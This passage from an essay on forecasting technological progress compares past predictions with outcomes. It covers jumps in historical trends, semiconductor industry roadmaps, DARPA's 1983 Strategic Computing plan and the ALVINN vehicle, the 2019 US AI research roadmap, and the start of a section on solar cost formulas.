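These studies support giving a jump in AI a modest probability, even if we can't describe the jump, and they rule out treating jumps as nearly impossible. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common". Sempere raised the probability of a large and robust jump in AI to 30 percent, but calls the adjustment unprincipled. Another commenter accepted a 24 percent chance of a jump over a field's whole history, but still gave AI a much lower probability. A related objection is that a jump somewhere in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI.

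Discontinuities were also more common in some kinds of trends. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Measures close to a product's main purpose had very few, and none larger than a century of progress at the previous rate. If AI follows the same pattern, a leap on one narrow AI test is more likely than a leap in how much useful work AI does.

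AI Impacts checked two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. Chess ratings rose so steadily that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But measuring in years makes jumps hard to find in a fast field. If a quantity doubles every year, a sudden hundredfold gain equals less than seven years of progress and doesn't count as substantial. For AI, it would be useful to record the size of a gain as well as its equivalent in years.

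The study's most useful pattern for AI may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should expect faster progress after a jump, and those who treat the jump as a one-off will again predict advances too late.

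One critic, commenting on Sempere's post, thinks that asking whether progress was discontinuous is nearly useless for judging risk. The critic argues that almost anything can look continuous with enough archival data, including the coronavirus pandemic, whose case numbers followed a smooth curve. The critic would instead ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond, and gives the example of how progress in large ships looked from Tokugawa Japan. That question is more useful for preparedness, but it is harder to answer from a table of records.

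## Semiconductor roadmaps, 1994 to 2017

The AI Impacts list includes only successes, but the chip industry's record also includes failed plans. For over two decades, the industry's engineers published and regularly revised tables of dated goals reaching fifteen years ahead, so anyone can compare them with what factories later made. The forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 1994, engineers forecast smaller chip features up to four years later than factories produced them, and in 2001 they forecast clock speeds several times higher than processors ever reached.

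### How engineers filled in the tables

The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first roadmap in 1992, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in market share. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* traces the later editions. The association published the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with a full revision every other year. The ITRS ended in 2015, and its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), issued its first report in 2017.

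For each edition, a central committee set the main numbers, such as the smallest feature size for each year. Working groups for lithography (printing the patterns), wiring, packaging and other areas then worked out what their field would have to deliver. More than half of the 839 experts who worked on the 2001 ITRS were employed by chipmakers. The experts gave only a few examples of possible solutions and endorsed none, because they wanted researchers to keep looking for others.

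The numbers rested on two rules, the first of which was Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. The 1994 roadmap used a pace in between, with the number of bits on a memory chip quadrupling every three years.

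The second rule was Dennard scaling, from a 1974 paper by the engineer Robert Dennard. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor k, then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches k times faster. Each also uses 1/k² of the power, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. k was usually about 1.4 per chip generation, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area. Kyu points out that this rule made fifteen-year tables possible, since a planner who had chosen the pace of shrinking could calculate most of the other properties.

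Each entry also had a colour. White meant that a manufacturable solution existed and engineers were improving it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that they knew of none. The fifteen-year span covered five generations at the planned pace, and Kyu suspects that the planners chose it so that the last years would lie beyond all known solutions. Each entry therefore held two forecasts, a number that extended the trend and a colour that showed whether anyone knew how to reach that number. When the ITRS warned against treating every number as sure, it was warning readers not to look at the numbers without the colours.

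### Through the red brick wall

Engineers called a run of red cells the red brick wall, because progress would end there without a breakthrough. The 1999 edition put a wall at 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which the industry might reach by 2005. Two years later, the ITRS still put the wall at 100 nanometres, but projected that the industry could reach it as early as 2003.

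Kyu dates the first 90-nanometre microprocessors to May 2004. In 2005 the working group on transistors knew of no way to meet any of its requirements beyond the 45-nanometre generation, but 32-nanometre processors appeared in March 2010.

A forecaster who applied the visible-path requirement to these tables would have wrongly expected miniaturisation to stop at about 100 nanometres, and later at 45. This is good evidence that the requirement can make forecasts too low. The red cells may also have contributed to this progress by showing laboratories where to work. Kyu reports that it typically took 12 to 15 years to find a breakthrough and prepare it for mass production, so researchers had to start while the cell was still red.

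Later editors became stricter about the red numbers. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* describes them as "only meant as warnings", not as targets.

### Feature size

The roadmaps measured feature size by half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a chip's densest wiring. The table compares the forecasts in two editions with the dates Kyu gives for microprocessors. Companies did not name generations after 100 or 70 nanometres, so those rows use the next smaller size, 90 or 65, and their errors are minimums.

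| Feature size | 1994 edition | 2001 edition | First microprocessors | Signed error, 1994 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | already reached | January 1998 | 0 years |
| 180 nm | 2001 | already reached | October 1999 | about +2 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | July 2001 | +3 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2003 | by May 2004 | at least +3 |
| 70 nm | 2010 | 2006 | by January 2006 | at least +4 |

The forecasts for later years are further off because the 1994 planners assumed too slow a pace. They expected features to shrink by 30 percent every three years, but from 1995 to 2001 factories did it every two. Three years had been the normal interval for memory chips in the 1980s, so extending the old trend would have given the same late dates. A missing route doesn't explain the error either, because makers of logic chips, such as processors, took the listed steps sooner than planned. According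 to the 2001 ITRS, companies often used the main table as a set of targets to beat, which quickly made parts of it obsolete.

By 2001 the experts had watched the two-year pace for six years. They acknowledged that it might continue, but again forecast a return to a three-year pace. Judged by the names companies gave their generations, they were wrong again, though the answer depends on what counts as the feature size. The experts listed 32 nanometres for 2013 and 22 for 2016, but Kyu dates the processors with those names to 2010 and 2012, three and four years earlier than forecast.

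But the names of chip generations had stopped matching their measurements. The 2013 ITRS reports that the half-pitch of logic chips stayed at 40 nanometres from 2010 to 2013, while companies moved on to generations called 22 and then 16 or 14. For 2013 it gives a half-pitch of 28 nanometres in memory and 40 in logic, where the 2001 edition had forecast 32 for both. Memory was about a year ahead of that forecast and logic about a year behind. Someone in 2001 who extended the two-year pace would have predicted 16 nanometres for 2013 and expected 28 nanometres about three years too early. The 2001 edition assumed the same slower pace that had made the 1994 forecast too late, but this time the forecast was nearly right.

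The editions define their dates differently. The 1994 edition gave the year of first shipment. In 2001 "production" required two companies, with output of 10,000 parts a month. By 2013 one leading company was enough, because fewer companies were still at the leading edge (a new factory cost about $14 billion by 2015, according to Kyu). First shipment comes before volume production, so the 1994 edition's forecasts for production were, if anything, later than the table suggests.

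### Clock speed

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs through each second. The 2001 edition of the roadmap listed clock speeds of 1.7 gigahertz for 2001, 6.7 for 2007 and 28.75 for 2016. Later editions cut the assumed growth twice.

| Edition | Assumed yearly growth | Speed for 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 26% until 2007, then 17% | 19.3 GHz |
| 2007 | 8%, starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007 | about 7.5 GHz |
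| 2013 | 4% | 5.5 GHz |

Typical products were slower still. Kyu, writing after the 2017 roadmap came out, describes clock rates as "often greater than 3-GHz", about the rate the 2001 edition listed for 2003. The roadmap's figure is for the fastest local circuits on a high-performance chip, which makes the comparison slightly unfair but can't explain a gap this large.

The trend broke because Dennard scaling did. The power a transistor uses while switching depends on three things:

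power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

In a normal chip generation, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.5, and clock speed rises 1.4 times. Power per transistor halves, which offsets the doubling in the number of transistors. In the early 2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because smaller transistors were breaking down and leaking current. With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses about as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many of them gives off twice the heat, so companies had to hold back the clock speed.

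The power problem was foreseeable without any new discovery. Dennard's 1974 paper had already noted that leakage does not shrink with everything else. The 2001 ITRS warned that high-performance processors would exceed the power limits of their packages by 25 times within fifteen years. It listed this as a problem for chip designers to solve, and its clock-speed projections assumed that they would.

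Until about 2000, clock speed had doubled each generation, partly because transistors switched faster and partly because designers made each cycle do less work. The 2001 contributors knew that designers were running out of ways to reduce the work per cycle, so they left that source of growth out of their long-range numbers instead of extending the past trend. This is why the growth falls to 17 percent. They did not correct for heat, which the 2007 edition was the first to list as a reason to expect slower growth.

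Extrapolating the trend would have produced a much worse forecast than the roadmap did. Growth from the first Pentium's 66 megahertz in 1993 to the roadmap's figure for 2001 was about 50 percent a year. Extending that rate gives roughly 19 gigahertz for 2007 and several hundred for 2016. In this case, knowing the engineering steps made the forecast more accurate, though it was still far off.

Computers continued to improve in other ways. Designers increased the number of processing cores on each chip, from one to more than twenty in Kyu's account. In the editorial *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, IRDS chairman Gargini (2023) credits graphics processors with returning performance to its historical rate of growth. Someone who concluded from the stall in clock speeds around 2005 that computing power would stall too would have made the opposite mistake to the roadmap's.

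### Memory cells

DRAM is a computer's working memory, and each of its cells stores one bit. Kyu collected the cell sizes listed in successive roadmap editions, which show how the same forecast changed over sixteen years. The table gives cell area in square nanometres, so smaller is better. The figure each edition gives for its own year is the closest to a measurement.

| Edition | Cell size for 2013 | Cell size for 2017 |
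|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | none listed |
| 2003 | 6,100 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 3,840 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 2017 | none listed | 2,650 |

In the 2001 edition, the red brick wall for this quantity started in 2013. By 2007 engineers had found a solution, a radically different transistor structure, and by 2013 they were past the wall. The 2013 edition listed 4,700 for its own year and about 4,100 for 2014, so the industry reached the 2001 edition's figure for 2013 roughly a year late. If progress had stopped at the last entry before the wall, cells in 2013 would have been 2.6 times larger than they were. The 2001 edition was less accurate for 2016, when it listed 1,900, a size the 2017 edition didn't expect until about 2019.

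The newer forecasts were less accurate than an older one. After the breakthrough, the experts sped up the schedule in 2009 and 2011, and the size they then predicted for 2017 was half what manufacturers reached. The 2003 edition's prediction had been within 6 percent. The experts may have mistaken a burst of progress for a lasting speedup. Grace's observation that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress would have encouraged the same mistake here.

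The wall for memory cells was twelve years away in 2001 and four years away in 2017. Kyu takes this as a sign that the trend finally had to slow.

### A late machine and an unlisted substitute

Chipmakers print patterns with light, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The 2001 ITRS forecast that optical printing would fall short starting with the 45-nanometre generation, which it dated to 2010. It listed two main candidates to replace optical printing, electron beams and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

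The 2013 ITRS calls EUV "the official hope of the industry" and attributes its continued delay to weak light sources, slow light-sensitive coatings and defects in the masks that carry the pattern. Samsung and TSMC, the two largest contract chipmakers, brought EUV into volume production in 2018 and 2019. The signed error relative to 2010 is minus eight or nine years.

Miniaturisation continued without it. Factories kept an older light source with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, shone it through water to get a sharper image, and split the densest patterns into two or more exposures, which nearly doubled the cost of printing. The lithography challenges in the 2001 summary include several kinds of light and electron beam, but not the use of water. The planners overrated a listed step and left out a route that worked, the same two mistakes as in the invented example of the four-step path. Here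 the mistakes nearly cancelled, so the feature-size forecast for 2013 was about right even though the machine it seemed to need was missing. Gargini writes that solutions to the industry's crises "often were quite different from what had been originally intended".

Other physical steps slipped too. The 2001 edition expected factories to move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across in about 2013, but by 2013 the expected date was 2018. The 2001 edition also suggested that manufacturers might adopt new transistor shapes, such as the FinFET, whose channel stands up like a fin, by about 2007. Companies announced FinFET production for 2012, but by then the experts had moved their date to 2015. The first date was therefore five years too early and the later one three years too late. The experts may have overcorrected for their earlier optimism.

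### Stacked memory

In 2001, the plan for improving flash memory, which stores data without power, was to continue shrinking it. The main flash problems in the 2001 roadmap summary concern the thickness of insulating layers. The summary also calls for new types of memory and new "storage concepts", a placeholder for ideas nobody had yet, but it does not list stacking flash cells on top of one another.

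By 2013 manufacturers were stacking flash cells in layers. The roadmap already had a model for stacked flash, but the experts had to update it after a company introduced a chip with 24 layers. That chip had 64-nanometre features, while flat flash was down to 18. If the cells have the same layout, features 3.6 times coarser make each cell take up nearly 13 times the area, but with 24 layers the chip still holds almost twice as many cells per square millimetre. This progress would look like a step backwards on the roadmap's feature-size row.

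The phrase "did not foresee" overstates this omission, since the experts added stacking once laboratories were working on it. But the 2001 summary gave planners no date for stacked flash, so the case belongs in the separate count of omissions.

### Did the roadmap make itself true?

Critics object that the roadmap partly caused what it predicted. Suppliers had to decide years in advance which machines to develop, and its tables showed them what chipmakers would want and when. If they all prepared for the same year, the industry was more likely to be ready by then. The 2013 ITRS accepts this "to a certain extent", because companies measured themselves against the roadmap and it encouraged research. It also says that the roadmap is "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus.

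Kyu gives the roadmap a smaller role. It did not specify preferred solutions, set out a funding programme or account for markets. Companies had to pay for most of the near-term work themselves. The main difficulty in 1994 was money. Company laboratories were losing funds for long-term research, and a company that spent whatever it took to keep up with Moore's law might never earn it back. In Kyu's view, the roadmap helped mostly by letting competitors share information and avoid paying for the same work twice.

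The comparisons above are a rough test of whether publishing a target was enough to get it met. The same companies read every target but did not meet them equally well. Clock speed fell short by a factor of three or more, and EUV came most of a decade late although the whole industry wanted it. Shared targets could bring forward advances that more spending could achieve, but they couldn't remove a physical limit.

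The feature sizes in the 1994 roadmap also count against the objection that the roadmap produced the progress it forecast, because they arrived early rather than on schedule. A weaker version of the objection is still possible, in which companies treated the dates as the pace to beat and competition made them early. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same industry without a roadmap. Moore's law had held for about 25 years before the first edition, so it didn't depend on a roadmap at the start, but it may have needed one once a factory cost billions.

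The 2001 half-pitch forecast was still accurate to within about a year twelve years later, and part of the reason may be that hundreds of companies planned around it. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a list of steps would predict progress in a field where competitors don't share a schedule.

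## Roadmaps for AI itself: DARPA's 1983 plan and the 2019 research roadmap

Chip engineers in 1994 were planning to shrink something they had shrunk many times before, whereas people who write AI roadmaps have to list steps towards abilities that no machine has had. American researchers made two detailed attempts. In October 1983 DARPA planned a decade of work on computers that could drive, advise pilots and help to run naval battles. In August 2019 two professional bodies published a 20-year roadmap for AI research in general. Both times the planners expected too much from the approach they chose, and they left out the approach that worked best or gave it a minor place.

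### DARPA's linked timelines

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) lays out its plan in layers, with three military applications at the top: a vehicle that drives itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These applications needed abilities such as vision, speech recognition and language understanding, as well as expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules obtained from human specialists. All of that needed much faster computers, which in turn needed better chips. The bottom layer was shared infrastructure, such as networks and chip foundries.

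DARPA worked down from the applications to estimate what each layer had to deliver. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, it estimated that a vehicle moving at up to 60 km/h would need a navigation system with about 6,500 rules, applying 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems of the time averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could run 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

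The dates depended on each other in the same way, so a delay in any layer would hold up the applications above it. DARPA wanted signal-processing machines to reach a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. With that power, vision software would recognise simple terrain in 1986, match landmarks with a map in 1988, deal with obstacles in complex terrain in 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings in 1992. DARPA did describe the timelines as open to new technologies that appeared along the way, though.

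The vehicle's dates were targets, and DARPA made them more ambitious than the researchers expected. Clinton Kelly, who helped define the applications, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, asked experienced vision researchers what would be reasonable. Kelly thought the answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them", according to an interview quoted in the Good Science Project's history of the programme. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

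### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The vehicle was an eight-wheeled truck with a colour video camera, a laser scanner and a shelter full of computers. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it under a $10.6 million contract. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives DARPA's road speed targets as 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. The table's planned figures for 1986 and 1987 assume that speed grows by a constant percentage each year between those two targets.

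| Year | Planned speed on roads | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10 km/h | 3 km/h on average, over 1 km |
| 1986 | about 15 km/h | 10 km/h, over 4 km |
| 1987 | about 23 km/h | 20 km/h at most |
| 1990 | 80 km/h | DARPA had cancelled it in 1988 |

The vehicle may have started well behind DARPA's schedule, but it had nearly caught up by 1987. The Good Science Project reports that it passed a test on a 10 km/h course in November 1985, slowing for a sharp bend, which suggests it may not have started behind. Off-road, it was roughly on time. DARPA wanted it to travel cross-country at 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. In trials that began in August 1987, it reached 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about three quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

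These speeds make the vehicle look better than it was. It could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the staff chose cross-country routes without smaller ones. On roads, a shadow or a change in the light could make it behave differently from one day to the next. Martin Marietta's engineers had hoped that one vision program would cover most conditions, but they began to suspect that they would need a separate program for each kind. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot.

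After a demonstration in November 1987, DARPA brought officials and researchers together to review the work. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University called it "too much demo-driven" and complained that the contractor was looking for existing techniques to get through the next test. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the programme in April 1988. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and one officer objected that DARPA's was huge, slow and painted white.

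### ALVINN

A vehicle guided by a neural network called ALVINN passed 80 km/h in 1991. DARPA's date of 1990 therefore has a signed error of minus one year, which is very good for a seven-year forecast. However, the machine DARPA had planned never reached that speed.

Martin Marietta's software separated road from non-road by colour, and engineers adjusted it by hand for each road. ALVINN instead learned to steer from examples of a person driving, and in the process learned which features of the image mattered. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, published the first version in 1988 after training it on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. It then drove about as well as the university's hand-built programs. Researchers had only recently found a practical way to train multi-layer neural networks like ALVINN. According to the National Research Council, neural networks had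 been absent from mainstream work on machine perception for nearly 20 years.

In its chapter on vision, DARPA asked for "knowledge-based recognition techniques" and didn't mention neural networks. Elsewhere, the plan lists systems that learn from experience as a possible future extension. ALVINN still came out of the same programme's vision research, because one manager, Ohlander, hedged against the plan. He suspected that Martin Marietta would be too busy with demonstrations to try new ideas, so he paid for a second, cheaper set of vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, starting in 1986 with $1.2 million for the first two. The team there had no yearly speed target, so it could test methods that ran slowly.

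In the 1980s, a Munich research group's vehicle reached 100 km/h on the autobahn, using hand-tuned software that processed only small patches of the image, such as road edges. If this counts as the capability DARPA meant, its forecast was at least one year too late. But the Munich system didn't detect obstacles, and shadows, puddles or dirt on the markings could interfere with it. How accurate the 80 km/h forecast was therefore depends on how much the vehicle had to detect while driving.

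Extrapolating the trend would not clearly have done better. The Autonomous Land Vehicle went from 3 to 20 km/h in two years, an increase of about 2.6 times per year. At that rate it would have reached 80 km/h after another year and a half, in 1988 or early 1989. That is about right for Munich and two years or more too early for ALVINN. Two years of data from a new machine, all that was available, are a weak basis for a trend.

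DARPA overestimated the computing power needed for vision and underestimated it for language. The Munich vehicle's twelve computers together handled 120 million instructions a second, between 80 and 800 times less than DARPA expected vision to need at 60 km/h. DARPA's vehicle had more to do, such as classifying objects in open country, but a simpler approach to roads clearly saved a lot of work. For language, DARPA thought that a billion operations a second and a vocabulary of 15,000 words would be enough for an assistant that understood streams of text, which it scheduled for 1993. The largest version of GPT-3 does roughly 175 billion multiplications, one for each parameter, to produce each fragment of a word. At a billion operations a second, each fragment would take about three minutes. A smaller model might meet the 1993 goal, but probably not one a hundred times smaller.

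### The pilot's assistant and the admiral's

Lockheed demonstrated the Pilot's Associate in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, but this wasn't a concern because DARPA expected to move it to faster parallel computers around 1990. Computers improved about as quickly as DARPA had planned.

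The trouble came from the assistant's software, which consisted of five expert systems. When Lockheed's engineers first connected them, each followed its own strategy, and they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The engineers dealt with this by adding a shared model of the pilot's plans and goals. But nobody had a general method for recognising an aircraft's manoeuvre and working out where it would lead. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give this as an example of what kept the assistant out of real cockpits. By about 1991 it was clear that the project would not deliver a working product.

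The Navy's battle management systems did much better. In 1986, developers installed a test version near the fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor, gave it the same data that headquarters received, and let experienced officers find its faults. By 1987 it could cut planning work from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The first part to enter regular service helped monitor ships in the Pacific. That was a smaller job than DARPA had described in 1983, when it wanted a system that would also guess the enemy's intentions and revise its own rules after each phase of a battle.

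Speech recognition kept to DARPA's schedule, but with a method the plan had not listed. DARPA wanted a system that could recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary by 1988, and Carnegie Mellon had one in 1987 that was over 90 percent accurate at normal speaking speed. Managers never had to lower their final goal of 10,000 words. The plan's chapter on speech proposed matching sounds to stored templates and using knowledge of phonetics. The Good Science Project instead gives much of the credit to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of probabilities estimated from recordings. A few laboratories had kept working on these models even after DARPA cut most of its speech contracts in the mid-1970s.

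### Why the parts didn't combine

The historians Roland and Shiman give the fullest account of the programme in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support, partly because its director of computing thought that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency. In their chapter on the vehicle, which includes the heading "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", Roland and Shiman attribute its failure largely to demonstrations.

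According to the Good Science Project, which draws heavily on the book, DARPA director Robert Cooper needed the applications to sell the programme, so they had to start at about the same time as the research they depended on. The managers of the applications had no authority over the managers who paid for research on vision, speech and computers. Martin Marietta was supposed to link the two groups, but it had to pass one public test after another. Before one of these tests, its staff ran 400 trials in two months. The tests left them little time for new techniques from the laboratories, so they used what already worked.

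The Navy's success supports this explanation, because the developers there could improve one system continuously under real conditions. But the Navy's task was also easier, since a computer in an office at Pearl Harbor didn't have to see the road or hear commands over a jet engine. The Air Force managers of the Pilot's Associate gave a more technical explanation in 1991. They wrote that they had often needed technology that didn't exist, such as good ways to reason under uncertainty, which better management would not have supplied. Both explanations fit the planning fallacy, and DARPA's layers made it worse, because a failure in any one layer could make an application fail.

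### A goal without a path

In 2003 DARPA announced a race, offering $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. It didn't tell the teams how to do it. In the 2004 race, none of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles along the 142-mile course. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again 18 months later. This time several vehicles completed a 132-mile course (Brachman and colleagues give the number as four, five and six in different places). Stanford University's car, Stanley, won. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, attributed the win partly to extensive testing and to machine learning throughout the car's software. In 2007 six teams finished a third race, which added city traffic.

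In 2004, the only measure of progress people had was how far a car drove before it failed. That distance was nine miles, so anyone judging by it would have expected a long wait, but it grew fifteenfold in the next year and a half. Distance before failure tends to jump because fixing a car's most common fault may let it go many times further.

The races are a poor argument for abandoning roadmaps, though. The teams could draw on about 15 years of research on sensors, mapping and control, much of it from DARPA's own programmes, and Carnegie Mellon's team won the race in 2007. The vehicles also arrived later than the 1983 plan had forecast. DARPA had imagined a scout that could cross 50 km of terrain by itself, and it scheduled the vision software for reconnaissance for 1992. Stanley covered more than four times that distance in 2005, but on desert trails and without doing any reconnaissance.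 The plan was therefore at least 13 years too early, a signed error of minus 13 years or worse. Prize contests that nobody wins also tend to be forgotten, so one famous success doesn't show how often such contests work.

### The 2019 roadmap

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) summarises three workshops held between November 2018 and January 2019. The Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, organised them with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The 91 researchers who took part set goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, and more ambitious ones for 2040. The table gives shortened versions of the goals for five areas, with years counted from 2019.

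| Area | By 2024 | By 2029 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining abilities | Developers choose and configure ready-made components | Systems combine many components and ways of learning | Systems handle the unexpected through first principles, analogy and causal reasoning |
| Memory | Retrieves knowledge across tasks and tracks uncertainty | Judges the quality of each source and finds gaps | Adapts easily to new tasks and keeps firm memories apart from plausible guesses and imaginings |
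| Self-maintenance | Users make at least 20% of changes just by using the system | At least 80% | No routine checks by support staff |
| Customization | Fits its knowledge and behaviour to one setting | Adapts over long periods | Applies learned preferences to new tasks |
| Social understanding | Takes social norms into account | Reasons about norms that conflict | Copes with other people's conflicting goals, if necessary by negotiating |

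Neither these goals nor the executive summary mentions language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, in February 2019, a few weeks after the last workshop and three months before the organisers circulated a full draft. Gil and Selman discuss learning from large amounts of data mainly to point out that it is one of many kinds of learning. Their priorities include learning from small amounts of data and from instruction.

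For general knowledge, the 2019 roadmap proposed open repositories of facts about the world, in a form machines could process, that could "fuel the next wave" of AI. Search engines already used databases with a billion facts, such as the capitals of countries. Researchers would add harder material, including causes, physical common sense and the customs of different cultures. Separate modules for planning, language and vision would then draw on these repositories.

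### Scoring the 2019 goals

Only the goals for 2024 have fallen due. Most of them have no test attached, so any score is a judgement.

Developers can now build a tutor, a translator or a coding assistant from one ready-made language model and a few tools, such as a search engine. This meets the 2024 goal for combining abilities, although the workshop had separate modules in mind and a single model now does most of their work. The 2029 goal is so loosely worded that current systems meet it easily. The 2034 goal has arrived early in mathematics, where Williams reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Finding a proof is some evidence of creative reasoning, but it doesn't show that a system will respond sensibly when something unexpected happens during a practical task.

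The roadmap's forecasts about memory were wrong in both directions. AI assistants can already search many sources, compare them and report what they couldn't find, so the 2029 goal looks mostly met about three years early. But models still track their own uncertainty unreliably, which was part of the goal for 2024, and they sometimes present an invention as a fact. The workshop described this fault well when it asked for memories that stay separate from "imaginings". It expected progress on uncertainty to come before progress on judging sources, but the reverse happened.

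Self-maintenance is the only area with numbers, and they don't help much because the result depends on what counts as a change. Users probably make far more than 80 percent of all changes if typing a new instruction counts as extending the system, but almost none if a change has to alter the model itself, because companies train new versions and replace the old ones. The goal for 2040 was a system that learns continually for years with hardly any help from its designers, and ordinary assistants don't do that.

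Customization has advanced faster than planned. In 2019 Gil and Selman complained that assistants such as Alexa couldn't take instructions about how to behave. Users can now give these in plain words, and some assistants keep notes about a person between conversations. The same instructions work for a new task or in another company's assistant, which comes close to one of the goals for 2040. Social understanding has also advanced faster than planned, at least in conversation, where models can discuss a clash between two norms well enough to meet the 2029 goal. It is less clear that they reliably act on such judgements when unsupervised.

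By this scoring, most of the 2029 goals outside self-maintenance have been largely met, at least three years early. Some of that comes from reading vague goals generously. A stricter judge would want tests written in 2019, but the researchers wrote none. Without such tests, nobody can draw a trend line for the same goals and compare it with the roadmap. DARPA's 1983 plan is much easier to score because a speed in km/h is less open to interpretation.

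The roadmap also makes one broad forecast, that even after 20 years AI systems "will be far from having general intelligent capabilities". To explain what makes human intelligence so versatile, Gil and Selman quote a list of abilities from a Stanford study: reasoning, achieving goals, using language, responding to the senses, proving theorems, playing difficult games, summarising information, making art and music, and writing histories. General-purpose models in 2026 can do all of these to some degree. Gil and Selman didn't define "far", and a sceptic could still point to weaknesses in continual learning or manual work. But the forecast runs to 2039, and after seven years it already looks too low.

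### What the planners meant to write down

Planners in 1983 wanted programmers to write down the rules and models a vehicle would need to interpret a scene, but ALVINN learned what it needed from examples of driving. Planners in 2019 wanted researchers to build up a store of common sense and social customs, and language models absorbed a great deal of both from ordinary text. Each plan included a large job that turned out to be unnecessary, or at least much smaller than expected, so anyone who estimated the date from the size of that job would have expected the capability too late.

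The planners had a reasonable idea of which components would be useful, though they judged poorly which one would contribute most. Carnegie Mellon's next driving system, RALPH, combined ideas from ALVINN with explicit models of the road, and in 1995 it steered a vehicle for 98 percent of the way from Washington to San Diego. Language models also work better with search engines and other separate tools, which gives some support to the modular design in the 2019 roadmap.

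### Plans that had to raise money

Both documents were also requests for funding. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, thought it was a mistake to promise particular applications, because nobody could know what research would produce. Cooper thought Washington wouldn't pay for a "technology base" without being told what it would do and when. Cooper's version won, and the programme's budget was due to rise from $50 million in its first year to $150 million in its third. Gil and Selman asked for national research centres, each with about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers, 500 students and ten years of funding.

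The need for money probably pushed the two sets of forecasts in opposite directions. DARPA had to show that spending would soon produce something a commander could use, which favoured early dates. In 2019, the academics had to explain why the government should fund research when technology companies were already spending heavily on AI, which gave them a reason to stress what companies couldn't do. They wrote that without answers to foundational questions, industry's applications "will bring limited innovations". They may well have believed it, since many researchers did, but companies went on to build the language models.

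The 2019 roadmap's goals also assumed substantial federal investment for 20 years. If a goal is late, a lack of that funding may be the reason, but it can't explain why companies reached other goals early by another route.

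## Solar power and other technologies where the methods were compared directly

Solar panels have had a price since the late 1950s, and energy researchers have published thousands of projections of that price because governments use them to plan power systems. Researchers can therefore compare expert forecasts and formula-based forecasts of the same prices with what the panels later cost. AI researchers have seldom been able to make this kind of comparison, and the 2019 roadmap for AI research set goals, such as reasoning about conflicting norms, that nobody can plot on a graph.

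### Two formulas for falling costs

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes took less labour and material to build as manufacturers built more of them. Wright's law generalises this to other products. Under the law, cost falls by a fixed share, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

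If a panel costs $100 and the learning rate is 20 percent, three doublings bring the cost down to 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about $51.

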